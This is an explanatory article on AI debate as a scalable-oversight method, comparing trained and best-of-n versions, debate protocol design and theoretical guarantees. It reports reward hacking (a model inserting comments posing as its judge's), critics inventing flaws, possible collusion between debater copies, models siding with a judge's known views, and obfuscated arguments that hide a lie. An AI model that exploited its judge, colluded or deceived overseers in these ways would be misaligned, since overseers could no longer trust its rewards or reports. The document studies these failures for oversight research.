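# Debate protocols for scalable oversight: how training and inference-time versions compare

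## What AI debate is and where optimisation enters

AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence systems in which two models argue about an answer and a judge, usually a person or a weaker model, decides who wins. In the version favoured in recent training experiments, one model (the proposer) gives and defends an answer, while the critic, which is either another model or a second copy of the same one, argues that the answer is wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* for questions too hard for a person to judge unaided.

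A developer can train the debaters on the judge's verdict, which changes their weights, the numbers inside a model that determine how it behaves. Alternatively, the developer can leave the weights unchanged and use the verdict to choose among answers the model has already written. Researchers have recently used this second method to predict the effects of training, because training runs are expensive and their failures are hard to trace to a cause. It is not yet clear how accurate these predictions are.

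### Supervising work that nobody can fully check

Language models get much of their current skill from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained a policy because it acts as a rule for choosing an output given an input.

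Reinforcement learning then depends on where the reward comes from. In competition mathematics a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one, and in coding it can run tests. This is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count such rewards among the main drivers of recent progress, but they also describe a task that lacks them, in which an AI agent carries out an entire research project in quantitative social science. The agent's instructions are loose, and many of its decisions have several defensible options. Some requirements are unwritten, such as the rule against computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. No answer checker can grade the result, and an expert would also struggle to grade it from the finished paper.

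This problem is called scalable oversight, and the definition of the term has changed over time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two versions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues were concerned with how to align a model's training when people have limited time to oversee it. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were concerned with limited human ability, because the systems being supervised may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Li and colleagues use the term for the solution, which is to design training protocols that use the growing abilities of AI systems to help people supervise those same systems.

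The cheapest remedy is to have another model do the scoring. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a model's verdict as the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think RLAIF could become the main way to train models on tasks without an answer key, with each generation of models judging the next. But a model judge makes systematic errors, and the model being trained learns to exploit them. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge, it learned to insert comments that posed as the judge's own. Its reward kept rising, while its share of correct answers rose at first and then fell.

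Judge exploitation means winning through the judge's errors rather than by being right. It is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score should measure. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that it happened in every set-up where they trained a single policy directly on a model's verdicts. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will lead to the same problem unless the developer adds something to prevent it. They suggest adding a second model that earns reward by pointing out what the judge missed.

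### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by considering tasks of increasing difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks. There are others they cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. For still harder tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A system could point out those flaws, but a claimed flaw may itself be mistaken, and the person may need help to see that as well, and so on. A debate follows one chain of these objections until it reaches a claim that the person can judge.

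Two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making brief statements up to a limit, then a human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by maximising its own chance of winning. The original plan was to train both agents by self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself and updates its weights on the results. The strongest Go and chess programs use this technique. In Quanta Magazine's 2024 article *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving recalled that debate began as a variant of Christiano's work on breaking hard questions into easier ones.

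In their worked example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose it. The Alaska debater then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stays on this one line of argument instead of covering the merits of every destination, and it ends when one side no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. A debater who switched to Hawaii should lose, because Bali had already beaten Alaska.

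Debate rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrated this with a game between people. Two debaters can see a photograph that the judge cannot, and each may reveal one pixel. The honest player says that the picture shows a cat and that the centre of a certain small rectangle is the cat's green eye. A player who has claimed it is a dog must then explain the green, perhaps as a blade of grass, and also explain why there is no green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie needs further lies to support it, and the honest player has to refute only one. The honest player usually won, though the games were informal and the paper reports no numerical results for them.

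Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their own positions, so neither has to lie, and neither is rewarded for defending an answer picked because it is false. In many later experiments, researchers instead assigned each debater an answer to defend, right or wrong. This is convenient for testing a judge, but it cannot show whether a model has become more inclined to give right answers, because the experimenter chose the answers.

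Irving and colleagues used an argument from complexity theory to suggest that a limited judge could settle very hard questions if both debaters played perfectly, but they acknowledged that real models do not play perfectly and real judges have prejudices. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other may never change the judge's mind. Self-play might also cycle, with both agents learning honesty and forgetting how to expose lies, until one returns to lying and wins for a while. Training a powerful system to be as convincing as possible also sounds a lot like training it to deceive, to which Irving and colleagues replied that ordinary reinforcement learning already produces agents that fool their reward functions. They considered rewarding both agents for honest conduct but rejected the idea because, without an independent definition of honesty, the two could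 collude on a consistent pair of lies.

OpenAI's 2018 announcement, *AI safety via debate*, compared the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. It also acknowledged that no theory guarantees that self-play will arrive at correct statements. Whether lying is harder than telling the truth is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between judges.

### Training a model and helping a judge

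Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a training procedure, although much of the later experimental work did not train any models. In the original scheme, the purpose of the arguments is to produce a reward. They noted that once training is over, the agents can stop as soon as they have stated their answers.

Other researchers use debate to help a judge with the question at hand, and count it as a success if the judge is right more often afterwards than before. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, while random guessing would get 50%.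 In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge hears a single model argue for an answer with no opponent, and accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. When weaker AI models were the judges, some gained accuracy from the debate and some lost it. Consultancy is the natural baseline for debate of either kind because, like RLAIF without a critic, it lets the judge hear only one interested party.

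"Debate" also refers to group discussion, in which several models read one another's answers, revise their own, and then take a majority vote. There is no judge to persuade. *Debate or Vote* (2025) traced most of this technique's gains to the voting.

Debate as a training procedure is still largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols like debate in production. Li and colleagues do point to a close example in large-scale training for mathematical reasoning, where one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

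### Two kinds of accuracy

Experiments on judges measure judge accuracy, which is how often the verdict matches the truth, while experiments on training measure proposer accuracy, which is how often the proposer's answer is correct. The two do not necessarily rise and fall together.

The example below uses invented figures. The proposer gives one answer to each of 100 questions, and the judge accepts or rejects each answer. The proposer's win rate is the share of answers accepted.

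| Situation | Correct answers | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50% | 80% |
| Judge reads good critiques, no training | 50 | 47 | 2 | 49% | 95% |
| Training against a harsh critic | 70 | 40 | 5 | 45% | 65% |
| Training without a critic, judge exploited | 45 | 41 | 50 | 91% | 46% |

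In this example, good critiques raise the judge's accuracy from 80% to 95% but don't change the proposer. The proposer's first answer is still wrong half the time, so people benefit only if they consult the judge.

Training against a harsh critic does the reverse. The critic has become so forceful that the judge now throws out 30 correct answers, and judge accuracy drops to 65%. Yet proposer accuracy has climbed from 50% to 70%. This is possible because the reward still points the right way: a correct answer wins 40 times out of 70, or 57% of the time, and a wrong one 5 times out of 30, or 17%. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, makes the same point about judges in general. The verdicts have to be informative on average, and a judge can meet that standard while being wrong about a great many individual answers. (Strictly, the correct answer has to earn more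 than a wrong answer to the same question, which an average over all questions does not ensure.)

In the last row, the proposer has learned to win without being right. The judge accepts about 91% of correct answers and about 91% of wrong ones, so the reward carries no information about correctness and does not keep the proposer accurate. A developer who tracked only the win rate would think the run had succeeded.

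Judge accuracy is also a weak measure because it depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If a proposer is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer scores 90%. Kenton and colleagues therefore tracked their judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between verdict and truth, with 1 being perfect and 0 no better than chance. The coefficient is 0.60 at the starting point in the table and 0.00 for the exploited judge. Training against the harsh critic lowers it to 0.37, which still leaves a signal to learn from.

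For training, proposer accuracy is the measure that matters, because Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first response at deployment and discard the critic and all later turns. They are willing to let the critic lie, provided that the first response is correct. This view of the critic's job is defensible within limits, since a critic that misleads the judge badly enough destroys the reward on which the proposer depends. Judge accuracy also matters again if a developer plans to run full debates after deployment to catch bad behaviour.

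### From picking answers to training on them

Both ways of using the verdict apply optimisation pressure, meaning that they favour outputs that win. Inference-time methods do this without changing the model's weights. Inference is the ordinary running of a finished model. The simplest such method is best-of-n, which samples n outputs, has the judge score them, and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n applies more pressure. The one machine experiment in the 2018 paper, a game with images of handwritten digits, likewise trained no debaters and found its moves by search.

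Arcadia Alignment argues for using best-of-n as a stand-in for self-play training. Its researchers describe good results from optimisation at inference as "necessary but not sufficient" for training to work with a given protocol and type of task. Good results at inference may not carry over to training because best-of-n can only choose among outputs the model already produces fairly often, whereas training can gradually lead to behaviour that was almost absent at the start. Training also generalises across questions, so a model that fools the judge with a trick once may learn to use it on other questions.

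The claim of necessity is more open to dispute, because training may reach arguments that sampling almost never finds. A protocol could then look useless at inference and still help over a long training run. Kenton and colleagues hold something close to this view, since they think debate's main benefit comes during training. They also concluded from preliminary runs that the critic has to train alongside the proposer, while Arcadia Alignment, using best-of-n, saw no clear gain from optimising the critic. The two findings may be compatible, since the models, tasks and judges differed, or best-of-n may fail to reproduce the part of training that matters most. If optimisation at inference has an effect on answers or judges, will training have the same effect?

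## How the proposer, critic and judge roles are set up

Optimisation pushes debaters towards whatever the rules of the debate reward, whether a developer trains the model or only selects among its outputs. Debate experiments use different rules for who defends what, who speaks last, how votes turn into rewards, and what question the judge answers.

### Rival answers or one answer under attack

In the 2018 design by Irving and colleagues, the two debaters have the same job, and each states its own answer. This only works if they disagree, and two copies of a capable model often don't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how often its debaters could solve competitive programming problems unaided, and the best, Qwen3.5-122B, solved 73.7%. Two copies of it working independently would both be right on at least 54% of the problems (0.737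 squared, and more in practice, because the same problems tend to be easy for both). On those problems, neither debater has a true objection to make. They can agree or argue over details, and if the judge must still name a winner, the reward goes to the debater that presents its answer better.

One way to guarantee that debaters disagree is to assign their answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, reduced each question to two options, one of them correct, and gave each debater one to defend. This means one debater always argues for a falsehood, which the 2018 proposal had avoided. Assignment also distorts the baseline, a lone consultant who in these experiments had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that this probably made consultancy easy to beat.

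They also tried a halfway version called open debate. One debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it would have given anyway, and its opponent argues for the other answer. The protagonist was right on 88% of questions about an article that only the debaters could read, 84% of ordinary text questions and 71% of questions with images. With only two options, one debater still had to argue for the wrong answer, and this was the opponent whenever the protagonist was right.

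Most of the 2026 experiments instead use a proposer and a critic, and the proposer writes its own solution rather than choosing from a list. The two always have something to discuss, and they debate the proposer's answer, which is what a developer wants to improve. The critic's task is also narrower than defending a rival answer. To show that a computer program is wrong, it only has to find one input on which the program fails, not write a better program. But a critic told to attack still has to argue for something false whenever the proposer is right. The designers accept this because they plan to discard the critic's speeches after training.

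A debater allowed to choose its position may still argue against its own beliefs if it can guess the judge's views. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded the stance that each of four models usually took on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They then told the model that the judge leaned towards the opposite view and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models frequently switched to the judge's side, but rarely changed sides when they knew nothing about the judge.

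The same models won more often when they argued for what they believed, which Carro and colleagues count as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that the judge, also a language model, shared the debaters' opinions. Across repeated debates on the same question, it picked the same side about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were arguing.

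### Who speaks last

In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues name each protocol by its order of speeches, with A for the proposer and B for the critic. In protocol A, the judge reads only the proposal, as in ordinary RLAIF. AB adds a critique, and ABA adds the proposer's rebuttal. Arcadia Alignment tested the same three sequences with best-of-n. ABAB adds a fourth speech, so the critic speaks last.

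Under protocol A, the proposer benefits from any error the judge misses. Adding a critic makes such errors risky, because the critic gains by pointing them out. But the critic can invent a flaw unchallenged, because the proposer can't reply. A rebuttal lets the proposer expose the invented flaw, but then the critic can't answer what the proposer says. Giving the critic another turn only changes who speaks last again, and it gives the critic a reason to hold back its most damaging charge, true or false, until the proposer can no longer respond.

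*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) proves how much a debater can gain by speaking last in a simplified debate. Two debaters each answer a question with a number, then take turns revealing facts to a judge, who forms an estimate. A debater's score is how much closer its answer is to that estimate than its opponent's. Suppose the debaters answer 0.55 and 0.65, and the last speaker can always bring the estimate down to 0.5 or up to 0.7 by choosing which facts to reveal. If the debater who answered 0.65 speaks last, it brings the estimate up to 0.7, which is 0.05 from its own answer and 0.15 from its opponent's, so it scores 0.10. If the other debater speaks last, it brings the estimate down to 0.5 and also scores 0.10. Either way, the last speaker's score equals the distance between the two answers, regardless of which answer is closer to the truth.

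The width of that range, 0.2 in the example, also limits how accurate the debate can be, because the error is at least half the width. If rerunning the debate with the order reversed changes the rewards much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

Experiments on speaking order give mixed results. Carro and colleagues ran debates in which the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying. Their judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models, by much more than chance would explain. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared the same arrangement with simultaneous speeches. They found no significant difference in judge accuracy and concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant.

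Judge accuracy is a poor measure of this advantage, however. A judge who would be right 75% of the time with no order effect, but is 10 percentage points more likely to side with whoever speaks last, would be right 85% of the time when the correct side speaks last and 65% when it speaks first. Kenton and colleagues randomised which side held the correct answer, so the two cases would average out to 75% and the effect would not show. The tasks also differed, since Carro and colleagues used questions with no agreed answer, where a judge has less to go on apart from the speeches.

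Rules about evidence can reduce the advantage of speaking last. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about detective stories, in a format modelled on competitive debating. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In their closing speeches, the debaters could reinterpret evidence already raised but could not introduce new evidence. The last speaker can still mislead under this rule, but the opponent has had a chance to discuss the evidence.

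The more common remedy is to have both sides speak at once. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, neither debater saw the other's speech for a round until both had finished theirs. The judge still reads the speeches in some order, but a researcher can swap them and ask the judge again. Carro and colleagues did this and averaged the results. They could not do it with sequential debates, because a reply makes no sense before the speech it answers.

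Simultaneous speeches are only a partial remedy for a proposer and a critic, because the critic needs a proposal to respond to. Later speeches can be simultaneous, but the AB protocol consists only of a proposal and one reply. For the same reason, a developer cannot randomise who goes first. Kenton and colleagues instead relied on instructions, telling the judge in the ABA protocol to ignore who spoke last.

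A last-speaker advantage doesn't necessarily make the reward useless for training, because a proposer who loses more often can still earn more for right answers than for wrong ones. It becomes a problem when the last speaker is so persuasive that right and wrong answers do equally well.

### How votes become rewards

In the 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues had the judge vote eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

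Averaging repeated votes makes the reward less noisy. If each vote in a debate has a 75% chance of going to the proposer, a single vote gives a reward of either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.43. The mean of eight independent votes has a standard deviation of 0.15.

The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed a zero-sum game. This makes no difference to how anyone should play. Subtracting ½ from each reward makes the game zero-sum. For example, the 6–2 verdict then gives rewards of +0.25 and −0.25. The subtraction doesn't change how much a player gains by switching strategies. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone, so the two games have the same equilibria.

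In practice the players' rewards do not quite sum to a constant, because Kenton and colleagues added penalties. A player whose critique or rebuttal exceeds its word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess, and a player that fails to write its private reasoning in the required format gets −1 instead of its normal reward.

Arcadia Alignment used a different way of scoring. Its judge answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct, and the score comes from the probabilities that the judge model gives to those two words:

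score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has probability 0.60 and "no" 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75, the same as for six votes out of eight. Best-of-n needs the finer gradations that probabilities provide, because with only a handful of votes many solutions would tie on a perfect score and the procedure could not rank them.

The rivalry between the roles is the same as in the training runs. Write J(a, c) for the judge's score after reading answer a and critique c. The critic looks for the critique that makes J as low as possible, and the proposer wants the answer that scores highest once the critic has done its worst:

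max over a of ( min over c of J(a, c) )

This goal suits the proposer, since a sound answer should survive attack better than an unsound one. It suits the critic less well, because the critic earns nothing for being fair. Suppose the proposer is right and would get seven of the eight votes. The critic earns 0.125 if it confirms the answer, but 0.5 if it makes up an objection that wins three more votes.

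### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose whether to agree with the proposer. It must choose before the speeches begin and cannot change its stance later. If it agrees, both debaters win if the judge accepts the solution and lose if the judge rejects it. They compete only when the critic disagrees. A critic facing a correct solution can therefore win by agreeing, and neither debater has to defend a position it believes is false.

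The drawback is that the critic now does well by predicting the judge. If it predicts that the judge will accept a wrong answer, it does better by agreeing than by explaining the mistake. Two copies of one model could settle into proposing and endorsing whatever answers the judge tends to accept, a version of the collusion that worried Irving and colleagues in 2018. A developer could give the critic no reward for agreeing, but a critic with no true objection would again have an incentive to invent one. Elasky and colleagues did not train their debaters, so their results do not show whether such collusion would develop. Their untrained critics already tended towards agreement, as most of their mistakes were endorsements of wrong answers and few were invented objections.

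They freed the critic so that the comparison with consultancy would be fair. The consultant in their experiments defends an answer it wrote itself, so any gain from debate has to come from the critic and not from forcing the consultant to lie. This is a good way to measure what a second opinion adds, but it doesn't test how a judge copes with an opponent that argues to win.

Allowing draws is another way to accommodate a critic that has no objection to make. Kenton and colleagues tried this in some preliminary training runs, which did no better than training without a critic.

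### What each party sees

Kenton and colleagues gave each debater private space to reason before speaking. The judge and the other debater see only the finished speech. A critic can therefore test several suspicions and report only the one that holds up.

Arcadia Alignment turned off the critics' private reasoning to save money, so the judge could see everything the critics wrote while looking for errors. They often reported a few flaws, realised they were mistaken, and only then found a real one. By then the judge had good reason to distrust them. This may be part of why optimising the critic had so little effect in those experiments.

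Private reasoning also lets a debater hide information. In one stress test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to solve the problem correctly in private, plan a subtle error, and then present the flawed solution as sincere.

Experiments also differ in how much of the evidence the judge can see. In some 2024 tasks, only the debaters could read the source article. The judge had to rely on quotations, which a software tool checked against the text. A debater can help such a judge just by finding the right passage. In the 2026 proposer–critic experiments, the judge sees the whole problem and solution, so a useful critic has to help the judge reason about material it already has.

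### What the judge decides

Kenton and colleagues told their judge to rule on whether the proposer's original final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. This matches the measure they care about, but it makes the judge's task harder. A critic may expose a real mistake in the third line of a solution whose final answer is still right. To rule correctly, the judge then has to work out the answer itself, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. Kenton and colleagues list this as a limitation.

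The alternative is to judge the reasoning as well, so that a real flaw loses the debate. The proposer would then have a reason to argue soundly, but would get no reward for a correct answer with a careless step. The instructions in the 2026 training runs are not entirely consistent on this. They tell the proposer that the judge will weigh both its reasoning and its answer, and tell the judge to fail any solution that relies on an advanced theorem without proving it.

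Arcadia Alignment's judge decides whether a program will pass every hidden test or whether a formal proof will satisfy the proof checker Lean. A single failing input or invalid step is enough to make the answer no, so a critic that finds one deserves to win.

The judge's instructions can also change how well debate appears to perform. Elasky and colleagues originally told their judge to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, require a specific failing input before rejecting a program, and lean towards acceptance when in doubt. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which weights its performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. With those instructions, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points on the programming problems with their main pair of Qwen models. When they removed all four instructions, the gap shrank to 7.3 points, mostly because the judge scored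 higher under consultancy.

### Telling the critic to be honest or to attack

Kenton and colleagues wrote two sets of instructions for the critic. In the default set, the critic is an "Honest Broker" whose first duty is to the truth. It should explain the one error that changes the outcome or, if there is none, confirm that the solution is correct. In the other set, called "Incentive-Aligned", the critic should present the strongest evidence against the solution. If it finds no error, it should not admit this, but point the judge to the step that most needs checking. The critic can follow this compromise without saying anything false.

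The critic's reward is 1 − r under both sets of instructions, so a critic that follows the Honest Broker instructions and confirms a correct answer lowers its own reward. After training, critics behaved the same way under either set, attacking and nitpicking. The judge's instructions seem to be written with this behavior in mind. They include a warning that the critic has been told to find flaws even in correct solutions, though the Honest Broker instructions don't require this.

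The critic's instructions matter much more when nobody optimises it, because there is no reward to override them. Arcadia Alignment's instructions forbid the critic to concede, and the proposer to concede in its rebuttal. Their critic is therefore hostile even without optimisation, and in that respect closer to a trained critic than one with honest instructions would be. Elasky and colleagues' critic is further from a trained one because it may agree. An inference-time experiment can therefore mispredict the results of training simply because its critic is more willing to agree than a trained critic would be.

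The protocols in these 2026 studies compare as follows.

| Study | Roles | Turns | Rewards | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Proposer writes its own answer; critic gains only if the proposer loses | Proposal; proposal and critique; or proposal, critique and rebuttal | r and 1 − r, less penalties for length and format | A weaker model, not updated in training, votes eight times on the final answer |
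| Arcadia Alignment | Proposer writes its own answer; critic may not concede | The same three sequences | No training; best-of-n favours high scores for the proposer and low ones for the critic | Weaker models; score from the probability of "yes" |
| Elasky and colleagues | Proposer writes its own answer; critic agrees or disagrees | Answer and critic's stance, then two rounds of simultaneous speeches; or no rebuttals | No training; both can win or both can lose | A weaker model from the same family rules on the solution |
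| Liu and colleagues | Two debaters with assigned suspects | Six alternating speeches | No training; human judges earn a bonus for naming the culprit | 369 people, one debate each |

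## What optimal play is meant to guarantee

The rules of a debate affect answers only through how the debaters learn to play. Theorists therefore ask what would happen if both sides played as well as possible. Best-of-n and self-play training both bring debaters closer to optimal play without reaching it, so a proof about optimal debate applies to them only approximately, if at all.

### The best answer against the best critic

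The proposer still aims to give the answer a whose score J(a, c) is highest after the most damaging critique c. That score is called the minimax value of the game. The invented scores below show how this aim differs from simply pleasing the judge.

| | Critic confirms the answer | Critic attacks the weakest step | Critic invents a flaw | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
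| Flawed answer | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If the critic always confirms, the flawed answer beats the sound one, 0.90 to 0.80. If the critic picks the most damaging reply, the flawed answer drops to 0.30 and the sound one only to 0.60. The proposer should then give the sound answer, and the minimax value is 0.60. Nested best-of-n approximates this calculation by using a few sampled speeches instead of every possible one.

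These strategies form an equilibrium in which the critic's best reply to the sound answer is still to invent a flaw. An equilibrium can therefore produce right answers without producing honest critiques.

A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent is a half-trained critic. Giving the sound answer is not dominant here, because it scores 0.60 against a critic that only invents flaws, while the flawed answer scores 0.70. The proposer has an incentive to give the sound answer only if the critic can find the weak step in the flawed one.

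Irving and colleagues hoped that in every equilibrium both agents would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They also hoped that self-play could find these equilibria and stay near them, and that the resulting agents would be about as capable as agents trained without safety measures. These hopes all depend on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

### Following one dispute to a checkable step

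What Irving and colleagues did prove concerns how far optimal play can extend a judge's reach. They replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can settle only questions it can answer itself. With one debater, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, like a very large sudoku. With a proposer and a critic, the answer to a question q is yes if

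there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1

This is the minimax formula again, with the judge's score limited to 0 or 1. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of speeches can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

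Irving and colleagues illustrated the proof with a dispute about counting primes. Suppose the proposer claims that there are 82,026 primes up to 1,048,576 (2^20). The true figure is 82,025. The judge can test one number for primality but can't test a million. The proposer must also say how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If it gives the true figure, 43,390, it is committed to 38,636 in the upper half, which is one too many. The critic challenges the upper half, the proposer has to split that in two, and so on. After 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it. Until then the judge only has to add and subtract. A proposer that gave the true count at the start can survive any challenge.

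The judge doesn't have to read much of the debate either. In cross-examination, a related method, the proposer writes out every step of a calculation, and the critic names one step as wrong. The judge looks only at that step and the two values that went into it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for a calculation with s steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For about a million steps that is 23 bits, of which 20 give the location of the alleged error. They also showed that for every problem efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits logarithmic in the length of the input.

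Irving and colleagues called the link to complexity theory an analogy and did not expect practical models to solve all of PSPACE. The critic's task in their argument is also demanding. In the prime-counting dispute, it must identify at every stage which half contains the false count.

### Honest debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 proof allows both debaters unlimited computing power. This could hide an imbalance, because an honest debater might be able to win only by searching through every possible solution, which no real model can do.

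Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the assumption for a narrower set of problems. If a problem takes T steps to solve, their honest debater can win with roughly T log T steps of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge consults people a fixed number of times, however large T is. The protocol uses cross-examination, in which the judge may also question a separate copy of a debater. The copy has not seen the earlier speeches, so it can't easily adjust its story to fit what the debater said.

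Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the protocol to judgments on which people disagree. In their example, a model reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn has to decide whether to exclude a study as flawed. The proposer predicts that three quarters of people would call the study flawed. If the critic disputes the prediction, the judge asks human raters, and the proposer wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three quarters.

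This version works only if small errors in individual judgments have a limited effect on the result. An average over many responses meets this condition, but a rule that depends on whether the number of "yes" responses is odd or even does not, since one mistake reverses the result. The "fixed number" of judgments can be enormous. Even with a sensitivity to errors of 1, which is probably as low as a useful task allows, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples to settle one dispute. The theorem concerns how the number of judgments grows with the length of the argument, and that number may still be far too high.

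In 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues planned to keep running debates after training, without human judges, and to trust the proposer's output unless the critic objected. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's more recent plan discards the critic after training. Even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose among many winning arguments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) showed that under cross-examination this choice can convey information unrelated to the question.

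The larger restriction on doubly-efficient debate is that the proposer must write out a complete argument that a patient person could check line by line. The halving method used for primes avoids this by expanding only the disputed part, but it relies on a critic that can find the false part.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest proposer can exploit that reliance. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly find out that the number is composite by running a standard test. The proposer then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it would have to factor the number to find out which, and no known method does that in a reasonable time. If it has to pick a range, it will probably pick one where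 the claim is true, and lose.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after such arguments came up in debate experiments. It undermines the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because this kind of lie is easy to construct and may be impossible to refute.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by changing the critic's job. The critic, called the estimator, only has to state how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw. The proposer, called the prover, then has to show where those probabilities are wrong.

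1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic gives the probability that the correct answer is yes. The proposer earns a small reward if its answer matches a random draw made with that probability.
2. The proposer says whether the critic's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. It also breaks the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. The critic assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
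4. The protocol draws a set of true and false values from those probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim above. The proposer gains if the result differs from the critic's earlier estimate in the direction it named, and loses if the result differs in the other direction. The critic's reward is always the negative of the proposer's.
5. The proposer picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. At the bottom level, human judgment replaces the critic's probabilities.

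In the factoring example, suppose there are ten ranges and exactly one false claim, and neither debater can tell which it is. The critic gives each claim a 0.9 probability of being true and adds that exactly one is false, which is consistent with its view that the number is composite. If the proposer picks a range and says that 0.9 is too low, a judge decides whether that claim is true. The proposer gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it gains nothing on average and no longer benefits from hiding a flaw from both sides.

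An honest proposer needs some protection as well. The critic could spread a large error about the conclusion over many subclaims, so that each probability is only slightly wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it.)

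Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it. ρ is 4 if two thirds of them do, but 50 if only 50 out of 99 do, because overturning any one of the 50 reverses the majority. A mathematical proof is also fragile, since every step has to hold, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker. If an honest proposer can find only unstable arguments for a correct answer, the protocol rejects the answer. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful, but not less safe, because it does not help a dishonest proposer.

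The guarantee is about a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (here the proposer) commits to a strategy and a follower (the critic) plays its best response. If the argument is stable and the proposer can answer every subclaim, with few enough exceptions, then at an approximate equilibrium the proposer gives the correct answer at least 1 − 5ε of the time, where ε is the error allowed in the theorem. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several critic updates for each proposer update, so that the proposer always learns against a critic that has adapted to its current strategy.

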